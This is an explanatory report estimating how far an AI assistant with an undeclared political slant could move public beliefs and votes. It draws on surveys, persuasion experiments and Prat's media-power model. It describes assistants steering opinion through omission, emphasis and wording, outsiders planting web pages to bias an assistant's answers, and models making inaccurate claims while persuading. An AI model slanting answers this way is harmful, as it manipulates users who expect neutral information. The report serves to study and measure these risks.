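# How far one widely used, biased AI assistant could shift public beliefs

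## What a biased assistant is and how changes in belief are measured

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are well-known examples, and the AI answers that search engines now show above their links serve much the same purpose. Each uses a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text which words tend to follow which. People ask assistants about recipes and spreadsheets, and increasingly about politics, health and history, where an answer can change what they believe.

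Social scientists have tried to measure the influence of political messages since at least the 1920s. Assistants complicate this work. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that readers expect a newspaper to have an editorial voice, but many of them see a language model as a neutral authority.

In a hypothetical country, voters will decide next year whether to build new nuclear power stations. The country's most popular AI assistant is good at tax forms and homework and answers nearly every political question fairly, but its answers about nuclear power lean slightly against it. A consistent lean like this is a slant, and it is an undeclared slant if the people asking want information and are not warned of the lean. The question is how far such a slant could move public opinion and the vote.

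A slant this narrow would hardly show up in overall statistics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias, partly because people rarely ask politically slanted questions. If one answer in twenty thousand concerned nuclear power, the assistant could slant all its answers on that subject and still stay below 0.01%.

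OpenAI also counts as bias any language that amplifies the political stance of the user's question. This fault is different from slant. It pushes supporters and opponents of nuclear power, for example, in opposite directions, so the public average may not move.

### Four forms of slant

The lean against nuclear power could take any of these forms:

- False statement: the assistant gives a construction cost a fifth above the true one.
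- Omission: it describes the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima and leaves out the deaths from the coal smoke that new reactors would prevent.
- Emphasis: every important fact is there, but cost overruns open the answer and fill three paragraphs, while low emissions get half a sentence at the end.
- Wording: "waste that stays deadly for millennia" takes the place of "spent fuel that needs long-term storage".

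Ordinary fact-checking catches only false statements. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), a proposal for finding gaps in AI summaries, explains that an omitted fact leaves no passage to verify, so the checker has to know what should have been there. Slanted emphasis and wording are even harder to check. Phan and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that a speech was well received and contained controversial claims, where whichever point comes last affects how the whole sentence reads. They list 38 such techniques in seven categories, most of them defensible in any single answer. The bias shows when someone compares matched answers. When asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 wrote a long and sweeping critique, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined a "blanket attack" and offered something narrower.

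Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested in *JANUS* how much slant is possible without a falsehood. They gave 12 model configurations six facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, and asked for a short summary. One version of the instructions was neutral. The other gave the model a role in an institution with a goal, such as raising enrolment. Over 160 scenarios, the goal barely affected which facts appeared. In the worst model, about one fact was gained or lost in every eleven summaries. Favourable facts moved earlier in the text, and wording shifted most. Depending on the model, between 15 and 30 of every hundred mentions of a fact tilted, on balance, towards the institution's goal. For instance, one summary said "just" 8,900 dollars where the source gave 8,900 dollars as a maximum. Omission was probably rare because there were only six facts to include. An open question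 about nuclear power has hundreds of relevant facts, and every answer leaves most of them out.

These forms of bias also overlap. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, graded AI answers about 500 contested historical events. They sorted answers that strayed from the factual account into four grades: a false account told as truth; a sanitised one that drops or softens the worst facts; "false balance", which treats a documented account and a propagandist one as equally valid; and a mostly factual one that still hedges or contains minor errors. False balance can look neutral, but its emphasis favours whichever side has the weaker evidence. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) includes another kind of bias, the choice of which issues and scandals to cover. An assistant has less scope to influence people this way than a newspaper does, because it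 mostly responds to questions.

### Where slant comes from

Training can give a model a slant that nobody intended. The text a model learns from has leanings, and so does the later training a company uses to shape how the model answers. Most larger models lean slightly left on average, according to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), though the lean varies between models of the same family and between issues. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, add that models tend to share the ideology of their developers' region and language, and that training for truthfulness can itself make a model lean left.

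The company that owns an assistant can also decide to slant it. It chooses the training data and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and it can change either without telling anyone. It is hard for outsiders to know when this has happened. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature debated a bill on abortion medication, Metaxa and Engler found in their weekly monitoring that GPT-5 was refusing to answer questions about abortion more often. The increase disappeared a week later. They describe it only as a possible sign of a company decision.

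The remaining source of bias is tampering by an outsider. Many assistants read web pages while they compose an answer, so an outsider can plant pages to try to influence it. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) simulates this with authoritative-looking passages that subtly alter dates, numbers and names to support a false premise. An intruder might also tamper with the training data or the system prompt.

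A sentence has the same effect on the reader whatever the origin of its slant, but the origin affects how many topics the slant covers and how long it lasts. A slant that is a by-product of training is likely to touch many topics and last as long as the model does. An owner could slant answers about one referendum and stop the day after. An outsider who plants pages for the assistant to find probably affects only the answers to questions that lead it to those pages.

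### Beliefs, attitudes and votes

A factual belief is something a person takes to be true, such as what a reactor costs. An attitude is being for or against something, such as nuclear power stations. A vote is an act, and it includes the decision to turn out. Each can change without the others. A voter may learn that reactors cost more than she thought but still support them because of the climate. Another may turn against nuclear power after a dozen negative answers from the assistant, without changing his mind about any fact. A third may come to oppose the power stations but not vote.

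*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports part of this separation in an experiment before the 2024 US presidential election. Participants talked with an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Candidate preference shifted mostly among people who had initially opposed the model's candidate, while stated likelihood of voting rose among people who already supported that candidate. A study that measured only one of these outcomes would have missed the other effect.

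### Points, standard deviations and votes

The persuasive effect of a slanted answer is the average difference in opinion between people who got it and a comparison group who did not. Some company assessments have instead asked raters how persuasive a message seems, but Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that such ratings rarely correspond to real changes in opinion.

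The simplest unit is the point, one hundredth of an opinion scale from 0 to 100. If users of the assistant average 46 on support for nuclear power and comparable non-users average 50, the effect is 4 points. Studies with other scales often report standard deviations (SD) instead, where the SD expresses how widely people's answers vary:

effect in SD = (average of one group − average of the other) / SD of the answers

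If beliefs have a standard deviation (SD) of 25 points, a 4-point effect is 0.16 SD. Among people who nearly agree initially, with an SD of 10 points, the same effect would look much larger, at 0.4 SD. An effect given in SDs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the SD in points.

Votes come in percentage points, and these are a different thing from points of opinion. Suppose that everyone above 50 on the scale votes for the power stations and everyone below 50 against, and that the slant lowers every person's score by 4 points. The only votes that change are those of people who stood between 50 and 54. Roughly:

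change in votes ≈ share of voters per scale point near 50 × size of the move

If voters are spread evenly along the scale, with 1% of them on each point, 4% cross the line and the two numbers happen to agree. In a polarised country with 0.4% of voters on each point near the middle, the vote moves by 1.6 percentage points. Where many people are undecided and each middle point holds 2.5%, it moves by 10. (The assumption that everyone moves together is less artificial than it looks. Coppock (2019), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues that people generally respond to persuasive information by shifting in the same direction and by about the same amount.)

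In real experiments, the share of people who hold a view can change by more or fewer percentage points than average opinion moves on a 100-point scale. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that, in the Harris–Trump experiment, the model that argued for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while the share of all participants who said they would vote for her rose by 2.1 percentage points. Chen and colleagues found the reverse pattern with immigration policy, where opinion moved by 0.363 on a five-point scale, or about 9 points out of 100, and support for one of the policies rose by about 13 percentage points. This comparison is loose because the scale figure averages three policies, but it rules out a fixed ratio between the two measures.

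In election results, a swing is easy to confuse with a change in the margin. Each person who switches from yes to no removes one vote from yes and adds one to no, so a swing of 2 percentage points changes the margin by 4.

### The persuasion rate

A shift of 2 percentage points could mean that the assistant reached nearly everyone and hardly moved them, or that it reached few people and moved many of those. The persuasion rate separates the two. It is the share of people whom a message moved, among those whom it reached and who did not already agree. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, a survey of research on voters, consumers, donors and investors, use it to put very different studies on one scale:

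$$f = 100 \times \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

Here T is the group that had access to the message and C is the comparison group. The symbols y<sub>T</sub> and y<sub>C</sub> stand for the share of each group that does what the message favours, and e<sub>T</sub> and e<sub>C</sub> for the share that the message reached. The symbol y<sub>0</sub> stands for the share that would have done it with no message. Researchers can't observe y<sub>0</sub> directly, so they usually use y<sub>C</sub> instead.

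Suppose that the assistant is available in the north of the country but not in the south, and the two halves are otherwise alike. The vote against the power stations is 52% in the north and 50% in the south, and 40% of northern voters asked the assistant about nuclear power. Then f = 100 × (0.02/0.40) × (1/0.50) = 10%. Counting voters gives the same answer. Of 1,000 northern voters, 400 asked the assistant, and 200 of those would have voted against the power stations anyway. The assistant persuaded 20 of the other 200, or 10%, to vote against them.

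The persuasion rate depends heavily on the figure for reach, which is often the least reliable number in the data. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric on Twitter and its effect on donations, calculates a persuasion rate of 0.94% if the rhetoric could have reached everyone in the relevant population. If it could have reached only a tenth of them, the same calculation gives about 9.45%.

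Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, describe a deeper problem with the formula. It divides the effect among people the message reached by the share of the whole population still open to persuasion, and these groups may differ. Suppose the assistant reaches 100 voters in 1,000 and changes the minds of 50. Beforehand, 60% of the population already agreed with the assistant, but only 40 of the 100 voters it reached did. The true rate is 50 of the remaining 60, or 83%, but the formula gives 0.05/0.10 × 1/0.40, or 125%.

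Jun and Lee's *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) adds the condition that nobody reacts against the message. If the gloomy answers annoy some users into voting for the power stations, the 2 percentage points are the net shift after subtracting those votes, and the formula gives a minimum for the true rate.

### Three kinds of study

In a forced-exposure experiment, researchers show people material they might never have looked for. Chen and colleagues recruited participants online and randomly assigned them to a chat with a persuasive AI, a video of a human advocate or an unrelated video. Random assignment makes the groups similar beforehand, so the difference afterwards measures the material's effect. These experiments can be very large; Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe one with nearly 77,000 participants. But people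 have to receive a message before they can accept it, and these experiments ensure that they do. In daily life, most voters may never ask an AI about nuclear power. Participants in the Lin experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), unlike someone who just wants to know what a reactor costs.

A field experiment also assigns people at random, but it takes place in ordinary life. In one that DellaVigna and Gentzkow review, researchers gave people in Virginia a free ten-week subscription to *The Washington Post* before the 2005 election for governor and later asked how they had voted. Nobody had to read the paper, so the result includes people who ignored it. Jun and Lee remark that the researchers could not easily tell who had read it, which makes the result harder to interpret. Field experiments are also often small. With 1,000 people split into two equal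 groups, chance alone will often produce a gap of 3 percentage points in the vote and occasionally one of 6.

Natural experiments rely on an accident that exposed some people and not others. In *Bias in Cable News*, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) used channel numbers on American cable television. People watch a channel more when it sits at position 25 than at position 65, and Fox News, a conservative channel, got its number in each area largely through the timing of contracts and equipment upgrades. The method would fail if cable companies had given Fox low numbers in conservative areas. So they checked that its position did not predict how an area had voted before Fox arrived, or how much Fox was watched by local satellite subscribers, who had a different, nationwide channel list. Such a study can cover real elections and millions of voters. Its result applies to the people the accident affected,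 here those who watched a little more because of a channel number, and its accuracy depends on the comparison group. Martin and Yurukoglu found that in an earlier study comparing places with and without Fox News on cable, nearly 40% of the places classed as not having it did have it.

This method is hard to apply to assistants because a new version usually reaches a whole country within days, leaving no untouched region to compare unless a ban, an outage or a staggered launch creates one. Researchers also cannot go back and find out what the assistant would have answered a month earlier, as Metaxa and Engler stress.

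### From one answer to public opinion

No single study covers the whole path from a slanted answer to a shift in national opinion, so an estimate has to combine several factors. The first is reach, the share of the public that asks the assistant about nuclear power before the vote. The second is the effect on one user, measured as the average shift among those who ask. The third is persistence, the fraction of that shift that remains on polling day. Multiplying these three gives the average shift across the country. If a quarter of the public asks and half of the effect lasts, that shift is an eighth of what an experiment would record straight after the conversation. Spread can raise this figure, when users repeat what they read to people who never asked. The last factor is detection, because the slant continues to affect new users until someone notices it and the company or the public reacts.

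## How much of the public's information comes through one assistant

A slanted assistant can directly influence the nuclear referendum only through people who ask it something relevant. Many people use chatbots, but mostly for other things. About half of American adults use one and roughly a quarter do so daily, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a February survey of 5,119 people by the Pew Research Center (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). About four in ten use chatbots to search for information, but only 13% use them to get news.

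Pew's newest figures on news come from August 2026. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots Has Ticked Up*, reports that 3% of adults get news from chatbots often, 12% sometimes, 20% rarely and 65% never. The share who get news from them at least sometimes is therefore 15%, up from 9% a year earlier. In total, 35% ever get news from chatbots, and 1% prefer them to other ways of getting news.

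AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that daily chatbot use rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026. The 11% is less than half of Pew's figure for daily use. AP-NORC asked about sources of information, so its respondents probably left out much of their chatbot use at work or for fun.

### Why estimates for elections run from 8% to 40%

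The gap between estimates is even wider for elections. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers put the share of American adults who have used AI for election information at between 8% and 40%, "depending on how you ask". The low figure comes from Pew, and the high one from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center.

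*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 5,273 adults on 12–18 October, about three weeks before the midterm elections. Pew's question was narrow, covering only people who said they were using chatbots for information related to those elections. Someone who asked ChatGPT how tariffs work might well have answered no, and so might someone who looked up a candidate in the spring and then forgot about it. The survey was also too early to count people who first asked a chatbot about the elections on the eve of the vote.

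A broader question gives a much higher number. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults in April, about 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics. That leaves roughly 44% who do so at least occasionally, on any political subject and at any time. The 40% from the two civic organisations is close to this, and question wording probably explains most of the gap with Pew's 8%. Asking about "AI" rather than chatbots can also raise the figure, because someone who reads an AI summary on Google has used AI without opening a chatbot. Sampling error explains very little of the gap, since the margin of error on Pew's 8% is only 1.5 percentage points.

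The newsletter caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports on a May poll of 1,892 registered voters. Of those polled, 15% said they were somewhat or very likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, and 58% said they were very unlikely to.

For a single referendum, 8% to 15% seems a sensible range for the share of people who deliberately consult a chatbot about the vote. The figure of about 40% is better suited to opinions that form over years, as when someone asks about energy prices one month and nuclear waste the next. Even then it is a high estimate, because it includes people who asked about politics once and never mentioned energy.

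These users differ from voters as a whole. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on the October survey, gives figures of 11% for adults under 50 and 4% for older adults. In caucusai's poll, 9% of voters who were undecided about the congressional election planned to use a chatbot, compared with 15% of Democratic voters and 17% of Republican voters. A biased chatbot would therefore miss many undecided voters, who may be the easiest to persuade.

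People who use AI for election information often want more than dates or addresses. In Pew's survey, 76% of them looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked something they had heard or read elsewhere, and 40% asked for suggestions about how to decide whom to vote for. That last group is about 3% of all adults.

All these numbers could soon be out of date. As caucusai points out, 4% of American voters looked for political information online in 1996, 18% in 2000 and 29% in 2004.

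### AI answers in search engines

Many people get answers from an AI without meaning to. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten American adults read AI summaries in search engines, and another one in ten are not sure whether they do. Surveys may miss some of this exposure because, according to the newsletter anchorchange, voters who read a summary will "just think they Googled something". In caucusai's poll, 62% of voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, four times as many as expected to use a chatbot.

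No survey shows how many of them will read an AI summary about the election, since Google does not produce one for every search. But if only a quarter of that 62% did, there would be as many of them as voters who planned to ask a chatbot.

### The share of the leading assistant

ChatGPT is by far the most popular chatbot. In February 2026, 44% of American adults used it, up from 34% a year earlier. About a quarter used Google's Gemini, fewer used Copilot or Meta AI, and about a tenth or less used Grok, Claude or Character.ai.

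Of all adults, 49% use a chatbot and 44% use ChatGPT, so about nine in ten chatbot users use ChatGPT. Its share of their questions must be lower, because many of them also use other chatbots. Since 25% of adults use Gemini, at least 20% must use both Gemini and ChatGPT. If exactly 20% use both and split their questions equally, and nobody uses a third chatbot, ChatGPT answers all the questions of 24% of adults and half the questions of another 20%. That is about 70% of all questions if each user asks the same number. Including Copilot, Meta AI and other chatbots would lower this figure, while it would be higher if people who use both ChatGPT and Gemini mostly use ChatGPT.

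Google's AI summaries may still reach more people than ChatGPT does. Google dominates web search, so a large part of the 60% who read AI summaries must be reading Google's. A company that owned both a leading search engine and a popular chatbot could slant both at once.

### What happens to clicks when a summary appears

A reader who doubts a summary can open the pages below it. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested how much these summaries, which Google calls AI Overviews, reduce such visits. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95% of these two groups noticed no change or were unsure. The extension redirected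 the remaining 295 people's searches to Google's conversational AI Mode, but so many dropped out or found ways around it that Agarwal and Sen treat this group's results as exploratory.

Google had a summary for about 42% of searches. In these searches, people who saw the summary clicked on an average of 0.38 organic links (unpaid links to outside websites), compared with 0.61 for people whose summary was hidden. With the summary, 72% of searches ended without an organic click, compared with 54% without it. These numbers come from the first draft. In the revised analysis, which Agarwal and Sen summarise in the online magazine ProMarket, organic clicks fell by 39.8%. The two groups behaved alike when Google had no summary, as expected if the summaries caused the difference. The effect came almost entirely from summaries at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them.

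An earlier Pew study, which Fortune (2025) covered, found a similar pattern without an experiment. In that study, 8% of users who saw a summary clicked on a traditional link, half the rate of users who did not see one. That comparison could be misleading, because Google may show summaries mainly for questions that need no further reading. The experiment suggests that this matters little, since searches for which Google had no summary averaged 0.63 clicks in the ordinary group, almost the same as the 0.61 for searches whose summary the extension had hidden.

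This means that in about 18 of every 100 searches, a person shown a slanted summary does not open another page they would otherwise have opened. In another 54, the person would have opened nothing anyway, but the summary now appears above any headlines they glance at. The links inside the summaries do little to make up for the lost visits, as they attracted only about 8% of all clicks.

Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking, though. Many searches are for facts like an actor's age or a shop's opening hours, where nobody needs a second source, and Agarwal and Sen have not yet separated political searches from these. People may also click because they want more detail, not because they doubt the summary. The 39.8% therefore measures how much contact with other websites people lose, and the loss of deliberate checking could be larger or smaller. People were equally satisfied with their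 searches with or without the summaries, so they probably don't miss the pages they no longer open.

### From reach to attention share

A voter who reads the assistant's answer and four newspapers depends on the assistant less than a voter who reads nothing else, but reach counts each of them as one person. *Media Power* (Prat, 2015) proposes a measure that separates them, called attention share. A source's attention share for one voter is 1 divided by the number of sources the voter uses, or zero if the voter does not use that source. The assistant's share is therefore 1/5 for the first voter and 1 for the second. A source's attention share in the whole population is the average of its shares across all voters.

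In *Where do people get their news?*, Kennedy and Prat show that sources with equally large audiences can have different attention shares. In their example, six sources each reach a third of voters. One television channel is its viewers' only source, so its attention share is also a third. Two websites share their audience with each other and with a newspaper, so each website's attention share is a ninth.

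Kennedy and Prat applied the measure to a 2017 survey of more than 72,000 people in 36 countries. The most powerful media organisation in the average country had an attention share of about 12%, and the BBC in Britain had the highest, at 34%.

Nobody seems to have published an attention share for an assistant, but the surveys allow a rough estimate. If the 15% of Americans who get news from chatbots at least sometimes each have four other sources, the attention share of all chatbots combined is 15% × 1/5 = 3%. For one assistant to reach 8%, about 40% of the public would have to use it as one of five sources. To reach 20%, about 60% would have to use it as one of three. A share of 8% would be plausible within a few years if use keeps growing, while 20% would make the assistant more important than the leading broadcaster in most countries. Weighting sources equally probably overstates the assistant's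 share, because someone who asks it about the news once a month and watches television every evening is counted as giving half their attention to each. Data on time spent with each source would correct this.

### The largest election an assistant could overturn

Prat's index of media power uses a source's attention share to set an upper limit on how much that source could affect an election if it were biased. Suppose that with honest information a share *s* of voters, more than half, would vote for the nuclear power stations, and that the assistant does everything it can to make the vote go against the stations.

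In the simplest version of Prat's model, each voter remembers one news item, drawn at random from the sources he or she follows, and votes accordingly. An item from an honest source favours the power stations with probability *s*. An item from the slanted assistant never does, because the assistant mentions only what counts against them. If its attention share is *a*, a voter picked at random remembers an honest item with probability 1 − *a*, so the yes vote falls from *s* to (1 − *a*)*s*. The assistant can just force a tie when

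$$(1-a)\,s = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{1}{2(1-a)}$$

The power index π(*a*) is the lead that the yes side would have had with honest information in this borderline case:

$$\pi(a) = s - (1-s) = 2s - 1 = \frac{1}{1-a} - 1 = \frac{a}{1-a}$$

With an attention share of 8%, π = 0.08/0.92, or 8.7 percentage points. Out of 1,000 voters, about 543 would have voted yes and 457 no. The assistant persuades 8% of the 543, about 43 people, to switch, and the result is a tie. With an attention share of 20%, π = 0.20/0.80, or 25 points. In that case 625 people would have voted yes, and the assistant persuades 125 of them to switch. The index is larger than the share of voters who switch because it measures the margin, which changes by two votes with each switch.

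This calculation treats every voter as naive, meaning that they all take what they read at face value. Kennedy and Prat therefore add a version in which only a share ν of voters are naive and the others either see through the bias or move to another source:

$$\pi = \frac{\nu a}{1-\nu a}$$

If a quarter of voters are naive, an assistant with an attention share of 8% can overturn a lead of 0.02/0.98, or about 2 points, and one with a share of 20% can overturn a lead of about 5.3 points. The naive share, ν, is hard to estimate for an assistant. About half of Americans told AP-NORC that they had little or no confidence in the reliability of AI information, but readers who distrust AI in general can't correct for the bias in a particular answer unless they know which way it leans.

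### Why the index is a ceiling

Prat chose assumptions that make the biased source as powerful as possible. Its owner cares only about the result of the vote, not profit or reputation. Users do not suspect anything and do not leave. Other media do not react, although in reality a newspaper might expose the assistant or campaign for the other side. Voters in the basic model also have no loyalties, so a lifelong supporter of nuclear power changes sides as easily as anyone else.

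The assistant in the nuclear example is also much less biased than the one in the model, which suppresses every favourable fact. If it only shifts the balance of its items from 55% in favour of the power stations to 45%, then by the same reasoning an attention share of 8% shifts the vote by 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 percentage points, and the margin by 1.6 points. This still assumes that everyone is naive.

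The formula could be too low for two reasons. The first, which comes from Prat's paper, is that a voter who remembers many items can be easier to control than a voter who remembers one. Suppose someone follows the slanted assistant and one honest newspaper in which 55% of items favour the power stations, so that only 27.5% of everything they read is favourable. They still have a 27.5% chance of voting yes if they remember one item, but with hundreds of items the unfavourable ones are certain to be in the majority, and they vote no. Prat's worst-case figures are therefore higher than a/(1 − a) would give.

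The other reason, which is particular to assistants, is that the attention-share index assumes a biased source does not change how voters judge their other sources. Most people who used chatbots for election information in 2026 used them to check claims from elsewhere, so a slanted assistant could also lead them to reject an accurate newspaper article.

Even so, the index is probably far too high as a forecast. Prat calculated that News Corp, the owner of Fox News and *The Wall Street Journal* at the time, could in theory have overturned a lead of 22 points, enough to reverse almost every American presidential election. He then adjusted the model to fit the effect economists had measured when Fox News arrived on local cable systems. In the adjusted model, 91% of voters were immune to its influence, and the index fell to roughly a tenth of its original value. News Corp still had a 9% chance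 of swinging a presidential election, because some elections are very close.

The table applies the formula to an assistant, with the last column using the 9% of voters who were not immune in Prat's adjustment.

| Attention share | Largest lead overturned if all voters are naive | If 25% are naive | If 9% are naive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% | 3.1 points | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |
| 8% | 8.7 points | 2.0 points | 0.7 points |
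| 20% | 25.0 points | 5.3 points | 1.8 points |

The 9% figure comes from cable television, where viewers could hear a presenter's opinions and change the channel. An assistant answers a person's own question, often in a conversation, and may be more or less persuasive than television.

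## What AI models achieve when they are told to persuade

Two large studies from December 2025 measured how far a conversation with an AI model can move political opinion. In both, researchers told the models to persuade, so the results probably overstate what one conversation with a slightly slanted assistant could do. Lin and colleagues (*Nature*) worked with voters before real elections. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*) compared 19 models on 707 political issues in Britain.

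### Conversations before an election

The American experiment by Lin and colleagues had 2,306 participants. Each rated their position on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump), picked the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them, and wrote a few sentences about it. The researchers passed these answers to an AI model that could search the web, and told it to argue for one of the candidates politely and with facts. After three rounds of messages, the participants rated their position again. Similar experiments followed in Canada and Poland in 2025.

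The participants may not have known what the model was doing, although Nature Asia reported that they did. According to the paper's supplement, the researchers told the American participants that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental" and explained its instructions only afterwards. The supplement is the better source, and by its account the American experiment was closer to a test of an AI with an undeclared bias than the press report suggests.

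None of the three election experiments had a group that talked with a neutral model, so the main result is the gap between people who talked with models arguing for opposite sides. In Canada and Poland this gap was about 10 points. Each model moved its own audience only about half that far, although Smithsonian magazine describes the result as a shift of ten points.

| Country | Participants | Gap between the two groups | Average shift towards the model's candidate |
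|---|---:|---:|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 points | about 1.4 points (half the gap) |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 4.6 (Mark Carney), 5.2 (Pierre Poilievre) |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 5.2 (Rafał Trzaskowski), 5.2 (Karol Nawrocki) |

Americans probably had firmer opinions to begin with. Their first rating and the type of conversation together account for 94% of the variation in their second rating, compared with about 79% in the other two countries.

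Voters who opposed the candidate the AI promoted moved more than these averages, while supporters had little room to move further. Likely Harris voters moved 2.3 points towards Trump, co-author Gabriela Czarnek told the Polish broadcaster Polskie Radio, compared with the 3.9-point shift towards Harris among likely Trump voters. These shifts are about four times as large as the effects of video advertisements tested in experiments during the 2016 and 2020 campaigns.

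The largest effects came from a smaller experiment, with about 500 participants, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among strong opponents, a model that argued for legalisation raised support by 14.8 points compared with a control conversation, though with only 99 people the true effect could be between 6 and 24 points. Among strong supporters, a model that argued against legalisation lowered support by 5.6 points. Among people in between, support differed by 22.7 points between those who talked to the model arguing for and those who talked to the model arguing against, or roughly 11 points per model. The conversations also changed this middle group's views on legalising drugs in general, but hardly affected their views on cannabis, perhaps because they had already made up their minds about it. A vote on nuclear power stations is more like this ballot measure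 than like a choice between Harris and Trump, although most people have heard more about nuclear power than about psychedelics.

### Stated votes and turnout

Some participants also changed who they said they would vote for. In the United States, the share who said they would vote for Trump rose by 1.4 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Trump model, somewhat less than Harris gained from the pro-Harris model. In Canada, the gains were 5.0 percentage points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre.

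In *Studies* (2025), a news report in The Star, senior author David Rand gives higher figures. He says roughly one in ten respondents switched in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States. These figures are closer to the gap between the two groups than to a single model's gain for its candidate. Rand also points out that voting intentions are not votes.

The stated likelihood of voting rose slightly, by 2.6 points among Trump supporters and 2.4 among Harris supporters. More than half of the participants had already put their chance of voting at 100%, which limited how far the average could rise. In Canada, the models had no clear overall effect on turnout.

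A stated intention is also weaker evidence than an action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in which AI models got participants to sign real petitions and give money to charity. But the size of a model's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on behaviour. An AI that moves opinion on nuclear power by 5 points may therefore change more or fewer votes than that shift suggests.

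### Facts and errors

Lin and colleagues also made the models argue without facts or evidence, which reduced the gap between the opposing groups from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Forbidding the models in Poland to tailor their arguments to the individual reduced the gap only to 8.4 points, a decrease that could easily be due to chance.

Many of the models' factual claims were wrong. The researchers had another AI model check each message against the web and score its accuracy from 0 to 100. In the United States, the pro-Trump messages scored about 22 points lower than the pro-Harris ones. Messages for the more right-wing candidate also scored lower in Canada, by about 3 points, and in Poland, by about 6. In Massachusetts, accuracy was about the same on both sides.

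A biased fact-checker could also make models seem less accurate when they argue for Trump. To test for this, the researchers showed 80 of the checker's verdicts to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, and on average, the group agreed with each verdict. They also gave the American task to 12 other models, and all 12 were less accurate when they argued for Trump.

The less accurate side was no less persuasive in Canada or Poland. In Poland, the model arguing for Nawrocki was less accurate than the one arguing for Trzaskowski, but each moved people by 5.2 points.

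### What makes one model more persuasive than another

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a model that argued for a set position. They could stop after two turns, but on average they continued for seven, which took about nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation, so the results measure the effect of a single model and do not need to be halved.

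The average effect across the conditions tested was 9.4 points. The effect was 11.8 points for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 10.5 for GPT-4.5, about 9 for Grok-3, and 8.6 for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

About two-thirds of this effect came from reading a single message no longer than many ordinary AI answers. When participants only read a 200-word persuasive message from GPT-4o, their opinions moved by 6.1 points, and talking with the model added 2.9. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier studies with results like this were smaller than theirs, and a small study can easily miss a difference of 3 points.

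Larger models were slightly more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computation used to train them. Among commercial models, size was not reliably linked to persuasiveness, probably because their makers train them so differently after the initial stage of learning from text. The newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one in a direct comparison, though the two are thought to be the same size. A company could therefore make its assistant considerably more persuasive through a routine update, perhaps without intending to.

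Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. In their most successful method, the main model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would change the person's opinion most. This added 2.3 points for two freely available Llama models and about 0.6 for commercial ones. In the preprint, the smaller Llama model went from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations had almost no effect.

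Personalisation added 0.43 points on average. The researchers tried giving models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and trained some on details such as age, gender and party. None of these methods added more than 1 point. A slanted assistant would therefore lose little persuasive power by giving everyone the same answer.

### More claims, less accuracy

The most effective of eight strategies was to give people a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than those given only the basic instruction.

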